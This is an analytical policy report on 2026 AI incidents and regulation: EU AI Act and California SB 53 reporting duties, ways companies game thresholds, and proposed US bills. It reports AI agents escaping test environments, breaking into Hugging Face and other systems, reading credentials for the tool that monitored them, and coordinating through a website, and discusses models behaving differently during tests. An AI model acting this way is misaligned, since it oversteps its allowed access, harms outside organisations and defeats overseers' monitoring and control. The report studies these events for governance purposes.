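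Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

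Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet.

### Two readings of the AI Act

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, therefore argues in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He also calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews article.

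The Act's definitions support him. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it commercially, and a company doesn't supply a model by losing control of it. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the duties on models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others.

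The same recital also supports a broader reading, since it provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will reach 10^25 operations, which is normally well before release. These rules would make little sense if duties could never arise before release.

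They show that duties can start before release, but they are weaker evidence that the Act binds a developer that never releases its model. Suppose Firm A, from the earlier example, finishes its run of 3 × 10^25 operations in May 2027 and keeps the model for its own engineers. On the narrow reading, Firm A is not the model's provider and has no Article 55 duties for it, while on the broad reading it has all of them.

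A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override one, so the narrow reading seems stronger if the model is used only in experiments. It is less convincing if Firm A's engineers use the model every day to write the software the firm sells, because that is hard to describe as research or testing, and the model may have become essential to a product for others.

Article 2(8) also has an exception that keeps testing in real-world conditions within the Act. The exception seems a poor fit, even though OpenAI's agents acted on real systems. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, meant to gather data on whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and OpenAI wanted to keep its models away from the real world.

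The Commission has taken a position between the two readings. An official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

Article 2(8) does not mention effects on the market, so the Commission would have to persuade a court to read that condition into it. Even with that condition, the Commission could not act against careless containment until the containment had failed and the consequences had reached Europe. If the same agents had broken into a company with no European customers, the Act might not apply.

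It is unclear whether the consequences reached Europe. Euronews reported that the Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU, while Hardwareluxx reported that it left other customers' models and datasets untouched. The Commission later asked both companies whether the EU had been affected, so it apparently still considered the question open.

Much of this dispute does not affect GPT-5.6 Sol, because Article 2(8) excludes only testing that takes place before a model goes on the market. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, the duties covered it throughout the test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. An escape involving only unreleased models is an obvious example of an incident that might not be reportable.

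### What the EU requires companies to report

Even when the Act covers a model, an incident must be serious to trigger the duty to report. The Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of four code repositories fits this list poorly but fits the Commission's guidelines better, because they also count serious cybersecurity breaches. Constantin reports that the agents had also compromised OpenAI, reading 956 stored secrets and gaining administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

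Article 55 requires a report to the AI Office "without undue delay". Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code of practice, which both companies signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. On 31 July a Commission official said that both companies had briefed the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI therefore seems to have met the deadline, since this means it briefed the Commission within about two days of detecting the breach.

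The warnings that could have prevented the breach probably triggered no legal duty. The Act does not require reports of near misses, and the models had not yet caused serious harm when they first reached the internet in May. OpenAI later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If an authority had received those signals in June, it might have asked why the evaluation was still running.

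OpenAI's handling of two other incidents suggests that much depends on a company's own view of what is serious. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had not filed an official incident report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

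The other incident involved DseWiki, a German website for developers. According to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, researchers counted 3,103 agents that had used it as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. On 7 September the Commission announced that it had received a report from OpenAI, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported this incident either, but the Commission's own statement is better evidence. The Commission's spokesman would not say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have sent it only after the story became public.

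### SB 53 and internal use

California's law also covers models that have not been released. The duty to report critical safety incidents begins with the training run that makes a company a frontier developer. A large developer must also cover internal use in its safety framework and in the risk summaries it sends the state.

That is more explicit than anything in the AI Act, but the quality of the summaries depends on the quality of the assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, companies have an incentive to assess less or not at all.

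The incident trigger has a more basic problem. Arnold and Llerena applied SB 53's four categories to the Hugging Face breach and found that only deception of the developer could apply, because the other three require actual harm. The deception category has three conditions, and the breach would have to meet all of them:

- **The model used deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** The agents evaded restrictions, but this may not count as deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
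- **This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** The breach arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.
- **It showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

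They conclude that the law arguably did not require a report. OpenAI's August account somewhat strengthens the case for reporting. The company disclosed that the agents had read credentials for the tool that raised the June alert, which bears on whether they subverted monitoring. It also called the breach a "warning shot", which a prosecutor could quote as evidence of risk. But reading a credential doesn't necessarily involve deception, so OpenAI would still have a reasonable defence.

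The research model might also fall outside the definition because of its compute, since the definition covers only models above the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI compared the research model's scale with GPT-5.6 Sol's, but that comparison alone does not show that either model passed the threshold.

The case against Anthropic looks even weaker. A configuration error by the company had already connected the test environments to the internet, so its models apparently did not need to deceive Anthropic or defeat its controls to get out.

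| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the law cover OpenAI's unreleased model? | Disputed | Yes, if training took more than 10^26 operations |
| Was the Hugging Face breach reportable? | Probably, if GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market | Arguably not |
| Were Anthropic's breaches reportable? | Depends on how serious they were and which models were on the EU market | Probably not |
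| Deadline | Without undue delay, or five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | 15 days from discovery, or 3 August if OpenAI discovered the breach on 19 July |
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services |

New York's and Illinois's laws, with their shorter deadlines, were not yet in force.

Arnold and Llerena propose a broader trigger for this kind of light duty. Companies would report loss of control and deception, but also other events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety and security. Developers would also report periodically on unreleased models, with some reports anonymised and combined.

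This could produce a lot of paperwork about trivial misbehaviour for regulators to sort through. The periodic reports should help, because a company could describe a hundred similar minor events together. An escape to the internet would probably still deserve its own notice, and such a duty would have required OpenAI to notify the state in May.

### What authorities did

The Commission could not yet act on OpenAI's notification when it received it, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In late August the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers.

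Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later described two groups of requests in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Roughly ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and roughly twenty received questions on copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. Constantin reported in October that one of the safety topics was whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

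The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control and mentioned the power to recall them (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the July incidents, and that by mid-October the AI Office had judged them insufficient. The office's later requests to the two companies included the panel's questions about containment.

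Both companies sell other models in the EU, so the Commission can question them as providers without first establishing that the Act covers an unreleased model. If they answer, a court may never have to choose between the two readings. The Commission can make a simple request or issue a formal decision, and Hardwareluxx reported in October that the legal form of these requests was not public.

In its statement of 25 November, the Commission mentioned no finding or penalty. If it imposed a fine, the companies could challenge the decision before the Court of Justice, where the Commission would have to defend its reading of Article 2(8).

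Any incident report that OpenAI sent to California would be exempt from the state's public-records laws, and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Bot Mutiny lists other American proceedings. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The suit relies on ordinary hacking law, which does not depend on how much compute a model took to train or whether its developer had released it. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent both companies formal demands for documents on safety incidents on 14 October.

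## How can triggers be gamed?

A company games a trigger when it deliberately arranges its affairs or its reports to avoid meeting the condition while the risk stays the same. Some gaming is lawful, such as staying one worker below a headcount limit, and some is fraud. OpenAI had not released the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, which made it unclear whether the EU's duties applied, but there is no sign that it held the model back to avoid them.

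A company can game five parts of a trigger: the compute count, the measure of company size, the capability test, the definition of a regulated model, and the place where the law applies. AI laws are too new to have produced much evidence of gaming, so the best measurements come from laws on employment, banking and car emissions.

### Stopping just short

In France, a firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council (a body of staff representatives), share profits with its workers and meet several other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* that far more firms reported 49 employees than 50. Twelve percent of firms had exactly 49 employees two years running, compared with 4 percent at 47 and 2 percent at 52. They estimated from the shape of the distribution that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3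 percent tax on labour.

American banks show a similar pattern. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US banking reform after the financial crisis, added duties when a bank's assets reached $10 billion and again at $50 billion. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, found that banks then clustered just below both thresholds. They had not done this before 2010, nor did they do it at other round numbers such as $20 billion. Crossing the first threshold cost a bank an estimated 0.41 percent of its annual profits, and crossing the second cost a further 0.11 percent, a total of about $4 million a year for a bank with $50 billion in assets.

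Such small costs can change a bank's behaviour because shrinking slightly is also cheap. In the model that Alvero and colleagues used, a bank that shrinks to the threshold gives up this share of its profits:

1 − (1 + x) × e^(−x)

where x is the natural logarithm of the bank's preferred size divided by the threshold. A bank that would prefer $11 billion in assets loses about 0.4 percent of its profits by staying at $10 billion, but one that would prefer $20 billion loses about 15 percent. The duties therefore hold back only banks that would otherwise be slightly over the threshold.

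The formula's reasoning applies to AI, but its numbers don't, because they depend on how banks raise deposits. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations would lose little by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24, whereas one planning 10^26 would have to give up nine-tenths of its compute. Stopping short should therefore mostly keep models that would have been just above the threshold under it, while honest efficiency gains can bring much more capable models under it.

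The evidence that banks avoid crossing size thresholds grew stronger when regulators moved them. From 2020, regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with thresholds of $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) reports that bunching below $50 billion then eased and that banks grew past that size about twice as often. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, more weakly, below $250 billion. Some banks still crossed the new thresholds, but too few to show whether those thresholds slowed growth.

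Liberty Street Economics (2016), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York blog, found too few banks near the higher Dodd-Frank thresholds to tell whether banks were avoiding them. The problem is worse in AI, where there are only a few frontier developers and outside estimates of their training compute are too rough to reveal a cluster of models just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. No public evidence establishes whether any developer has kept a training run under a legal threshold to escape duties. A single model just under the EU's threshold, such as Qwen-2.5 72B, is not evidence that its developer intended to do so.

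### Reporting a smaller number

Many of the French firms that reported 49 employees may have had more. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's headcount from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax return, and the spike at 49 disappeared. Just below 50 employees, about half of firms reported fewer workers than their payroll showed, and at 50 the share jumped to about 70 percent. Firms with 50 workers were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so reported headcounts came to exactly 49 more often than honest mistakes would explain.

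The duties followed the reported headcount. The share of companies with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent once that number passed 49, but hardly changed when the actual headcount passed 49. Companies that under-reported grew about as fast as the others.

Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much. They pointed to the threat of heavy fines and prison, and to France's 2,190 inspectors, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. They also found a fainter break at 50 in one payroll-based count, and higher investment per worker just below the threshold, which they took as a sign that firms really were holding back on hiring. But a firm that under-reports its headcount may show higher investment per worker for that reason alone. Under-reporting therefore seems the better explanation for most of the spike, and Garicano and colleagues' estimate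 that the rules cost France 3.4 percent of GDP is probably too high.

Employers reported the same workers on two forms, a payroll declaration and a tax return. Errors in the payroll declaration could bring heavy fines, and since 2006 payroll software has had to produce it automatically. Firms misreported the headcount on the tax return, where errors brought no tax penalty and inspectors had little reason to look.

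Training compute is similarly hard to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US federal government and the UK all rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them or to find undisclosed training runs. Because the EU allows a 30 percent error in compute estimates, a provider could also train past the threshold and report a total just under it. Deliberately underreporting would break the rule that a provider must believe its estimate, but a regulator would struggle to prove what the provider believed.

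Cloud companies could help, because their billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. These records don't cover developers that own their data centres, and no single provider can see what a customer does elsewhere. Software can also recognise AI training from a computing cluster's power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a result of 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but notes that nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. Chips that count their own operations would be harder to evade, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

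### Splitting the work and the company

A developer can also keep its own compute total low by building on other people's models. Hyperdimensional describes how Sakana AI merged existing open-source models into one that scored higher than any of them, using very little new compute. It also describes a Google DeepMind method for training one model at several sites, which could let universities pool their computers. Both are legitimate research methods, and their use to escape a legal duty is so far only a concern.

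The EU already requires a provider that merges models to count the compute behind each one, but it has not fully addressed two other problems. Distillation from a stronger model still escapes the count, and the one-third rule may miss a chain of small modifications. Suppose Firm A's model took 3 × 10^25 operations and three unrelated firms in turn each add 9 × 10^24, less than a third of the original compute. The total nearly doubles, to 5.7 × 10^25. If the Commission judges each firm separately, none of the three becomes a provider.

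Companies may be able to avoid size-based triggers by restructuring. A French firm could split into two subsidiaries of 25 workers each, although it would have to keep separate accounts and show that they operated independently. Garicano and colleagues found the break at 50 workers among stand-alone firms as well as subsidiaries, so splitting cannot explain all of it. The break became less pronounced when they grouped subsidiaries together, which suggests that some firms do restructure.

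The American state laws make it harder to stay under a revenue threshold by counting affiliates' revenue, but they exclude the revenue of an investor that holds a large minority stake without control. A developer might also lower its reported revenue by selling through a reseller. If customers pay the reseller $900 million for access to the developer's model, and the reseller records the sales as its own and passes on half, the developer may report only $450 million, below the $500 million threshold.

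### Passing or failing the test on purpose

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows that a company can cheat on a test for years. In the US, carmakers certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their vehicles meet emission limits. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, Volkswagen's software detected when a car was undergoing official testing and turned its emission controls on fully only then. EPA's *Volkswagen Violations* reports that in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 vehicles in the US were involved, from model years 2009 to 2016, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

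The official emissions test could not expose Volkswagen software written to recognise it. New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) reports that researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, first found the excess emissions. The EPA and California's regulator then began their own study, and the EPA issued a notice of violation in September 2015. A fixed test needs to be paired with a less predictable one, preferably run by someone else.

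AI models may also behave differently during tests. More simply, where the law lets a developer choose the tests, the developer could pick one on which its model does badly, test an early version, or make little effort to draw out the model's abilities. Anthropic admitted to weak effort in some of its tests in 2024, though nothing suggests that it meant to avoid a duty.

Benchmark scores can also be misleading without anyone gaming them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether models can fix real software bugs. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, and this contamination can raise scores. Of the benchmark's 500 problems, it also examined the 138 that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of those (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark) had faulty checks that rejected correct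 answers, which lowers scores.

Contamination, in which a model has been trained on the test questions, makes the model look more capable, so it would not help a developer avoid a trigger based on dangerous skills. It would, however, give the developer an argument for dismissing a high score. Contamination is more useful for gaming tests where a high score is good news, such as a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. A regulator can reduce the problem by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly.

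### Names and places

A developer could avoid a reporting duty by calling a new model an update. California requires a transparency report for a new or "substantially modified" model, and the developer is the first to judge whether a change is substantial. If it compares each monthly update only with the previous month's version, it might never file another report, even if a year of small changes adds up to a much more capable model. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each update with the last version they fully reported.

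A developer can't escape the AI Act by moving the training run abroad, because the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market. Withholding the model from Europe may avoid the Act, but the developer would lose European customers. It might still gain from using the model internally, which is why the dispute over unreleased models matters.

### Countermeasures

The table separates what researchers or regulators have observed from what people only fear.

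| Way of gaming | Evidence | Countermeasure in force | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping just short of a threshold | Observed among US banks, disputed in France, not established in AI | The EU can designate a model below its threshold | No US state can do the same |
| Reporting a smaller number | Observed in France, not established in AI | EU fines for misleading information | Routine checks of compute totals |
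| Using other firms' compute | The methods exist, but their use to avoid duties is only feared | The EU counts merged models and large modifications | Distillation and chains of small modifications |
| Restructuring the company | Some signs in France, feared in AI | State laws count affiliates' revenue | Minority investors and resellers |
| Cheating on or weakening the test | Proven at Volkswagen. AI tests have been weak, without proof of intent | The AI Office can run its own evaluation, and Illinois will require audits from 2028 | Random, unannounced tests |
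| Calling a new model an update | Feared | The EU's duties continue through a model's updates | A fixed version to compare with |
| Withholding release | Unreleased models exist, but the motive is unknown | State laws cover some internal use | A clear EU rule |

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no general rule against avoidance, unlike the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act forbids a company to split up its services to stay below the thresholds that bring it under the law. A similar rule for AI would deal with sham resellers and chains of related firms. It would work less well against developers that stop just short of a compute threshold, because they can nearly always say they used less compute to save money.

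California's SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a false compute total may not count as one, and the law doesn't require developers to publish that total. Its whistleblower protections cover employees who work on catastrophic risk, so they might not cover an engineer who only adds up chip-hours, even though that engineer could be the only person able to reveal a false count. New York's act has no whistleblower protections.

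Penalties and inspections work together. If a company saves G by gaming a trigger, risks a fine of F, and has a probability p of being found out, gaming pays when

G > p × F.

Suppose a developer saves 5 million, in dollars or euros, by avoiding a duty. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so the fine alone would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, so a detection rate of about 1.7 percent would be enough to deter it. Actual fines may be well below the maximum, and the calculation leaves out lawsuits and damage to reputation. Still, it suggests that the EU mainly needs random inspections, while California would also need larger fines.

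### Misuse by regulators and rivals

Regulators, like the companies they regulate, can abuse a trigger. The Commission has wide discretion over designation, so it could designate a model to put pressure on its developer, or decline to designate one to avoid a quarrel with the United States. The duty to hear the provider and the possibility of a court challenge limit the first kind of abuse. They do little to prevent the second, because a provider that escapes designation has no reason to complain.

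Rivals can lobby over where a threshold is set. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble with Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* argues that once Congress draws a line, firms lobby to move it, preserve it or evade it. The centre is a think tank critical of such thresholds, but research on banks and French firms gives its argument some support. In Garicano and colleagues' model, small French firms gain from the rules because larger competitors bear the cost. In Alvero and colleagues' simulation, the largest banks gain market share because medium-sized banks limit their growth and fewer small ones enter. A large AI developer that already runs extensive safety tests might welcome a lower compute threshold that burdens smaller competitors, while a developer with revenue of $450 million has reason to oppose lowering the $500 million threshold.

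Companies also have an incentive to exaggerate what a threshold costs them. Alvero and colleagues found that banks usually estimated the cost of Dodd-Frank to be much larger than their behaviour implied. An AI regulator could not easily make the same comparison, because there are too few frontier developers for a pattern to emerge. It would therefore have to audit companies' cost estimates before using them to set a threshold.

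## How would proposed laws escalate duties in steps?

A law with a single threshold imposes all its extra duties at once, so a company just below the line has a strong reason to stay there. Spreading the duties over several tiers, as banking law does with capital, makes each step less burdensome for the company and lets a legislature keep the harshest measures for the strongest evidence of danger. Proposals in the US Congress in 2026 mostly tied the lower steps to a company's size and only the last step to danger, so they differ from the capability milestones that Bengio and colleagues had in mind.

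### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. Under the bill, a company would become a frontier developer when it starts to train a general model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the three states use. Two higher tiers depend on money, totalled across the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

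| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly audit, regular summaries of risk from internal use, disclosure statement and fee |
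| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The duties accumulate, so a very large developer has every duty in the table. A company moves up only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. The tests apply again on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company can move up within weeks, while in California it would have to wait until the next calendar year.

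The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California's law does. Loss of control of a frontier model and unauthorised access to its weights both count, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours if at least one of the models involved took more than 10^26 operations to train.

The licensed verifier at the top tier has a harder job than the yearly auditor, who checks whether a developer followed its own framework, as in Illinois. The verifier judges whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard looks hard to apply, because a developer could argue that hoped-for medical discoveries outweigh a chance of mass death, and two honest verifiers might weigh them differently.

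An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the verifier had spotted the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. Injured people could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, proved by clear and convincing evidence. The threat of losing the licence would therefore have to provide most of the deterrence that lawsuits provide in other professions.

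When a verifier finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether this is enough, and Commerce gets the result within 30 days of the original report. If new evidence later undermines a clean report, the verifier has seven days to report it. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

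The bill leaves a gap between these reports and an emergency. A very large developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to answer its verifier, but the penalty section does not clearly cover a developer that answers on time and leaves the weakness in place. Commerce could narrow the gap through the rules it must write on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, named this gap as a priority for improvement and wants the government to be able to push companies to fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

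### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. A review would take place at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

This restriction conflicts with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and must account for more efficient algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let smaller training runs reach the same capability, as the earlier decay calculation showed. The Under Secretary might therefore conclude that models below the threshold had become dangerous but have no power to cover them.

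States couldn't fill the gap either, because the bill would stop them from imposing their own obligations on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports related to catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### The power to halt a model

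At the top step, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk uses California's thresholds for casualties and property damage. Frontier developers of any size could receive an order, which would cover even models that nobody outside the company had used.

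The procedure has two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and the Secretary can skip advance notice if the danger is too imminent. A final order needs a written finding of fact.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on Firm D on 1 March, the firm has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing, where the government has to show adequate evidence, and decide by 10 April. The provisional order expires on 15 April, so a decision on 10 April leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order. A final order issued on 12 April expires on 11 July unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.

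The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Each order must list the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must rescind it once they are met. Few of the triggers described so far have such clear terms for ending the duties they impose. However, no court can review a provisional order on its merits before a final order replaces it, though a court can hear a claim that the power itself is unconstitutional. Once the final order is issued, a federal court in Washington can strike it down if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

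Violating an order can cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully can bring up to ten years in prison. An order normally extends to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. It would therefore close the distillation loophole in the EU's compute count, but only after an emergency.

The section also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause has practical relevance because of what the Commerce Department had done the previous month.

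### The export-control action of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national inside or outside the United States. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes the order as an export-control directive. The order came two days after Amodei published his essay calling for mandatory outside testing.

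Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to the Miami Herald, presumably because it could not reliably separate foreign nationals from everyone else. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that access returned on 1 July.

The US government had already removed two frontier models from the market without any AI statute. Export controls depend on who receives a technology, so they needed no compute threshold, capability test or verifier. The episode can be read as evidence that the government can act within hours when it wants to, and also as evidence of what an AI company has to fear from an official with broad powers, especially a company that had sued the Pentagon in March over being labelled a national security threat.

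### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a bill it had drafted, the AEGIS Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill puts Anthropic's June policy framework into legal form. The framework covers developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

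A company has to meet only one of the two financial tests, which makes a large difference. Suppose three companies have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and each company's yearly figures have not changed for three years.

| Company | Yearly revenue, all from AI | Yearly spending on AI research | California's law | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
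| Firm C | $450 million | $1.5 billion | Lower tier | Large | Covered |
| Firm E, a laboratory with no product | None | $5 billion | Lower tier | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Firm F | $3 billion | $4 billion | Large | Very large | Covered |

Firm E could be building the most dangerous model of the three, yet the FRONTIER Act would not require it to have a safety framework or a verifier, because it has no revenue. Anthropic's test handles this case better, but all the companies it covers seem to have the same duties, so the only escalation is from those duties to a halt.

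Developers' ordinary duties would be to test models for serious risks, publish safety plans and model reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would review each developer regularly. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

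To halt the model, Commerce would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, who could order a suspension only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster. The harm threshold is the same as in the FRONTIER Act, at over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act's list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. No other federal department or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

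A judge has no stake in the AI race and no reason to punish a company for suing the Pentagon. But a judge knows less than the Commerce Department's specialists, and the department would have to prove that a disaster was imminent. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The test concerns risk and doesn't require past harm, but a developer's lawyers would certainly cite this.

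### The backlash and Anthropic's reply

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today, and that passing it might forestall stronger rules. The June action helps explain the concern about stopping models, because a law that sends Commerce to a judge and bars everyone else could take away powers the government already has. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical, finding the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, though weaker than the House bill.

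The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A month earlier, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026) had asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed and for safety standards set by government rather than companies. Anthropic took a similar position in June, when The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quoted it as opposing any override of state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's framework.

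Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics in a public reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the June framework for a few congressional offices that left out some of what the company wants in law. He promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also said that some members of Congress won't support a bill that leaves the states free to regulate.

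Cimino wrote that Anthropic wanted Commerce to be able to ask a court, with the support of an evaluator's assessment, to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". This would be a much lower bar than the one in the leaked text, because a model can have dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards for months before any disaster is imminent. If the revised draft adopts Cimino's wording, it will address much of the criticism.

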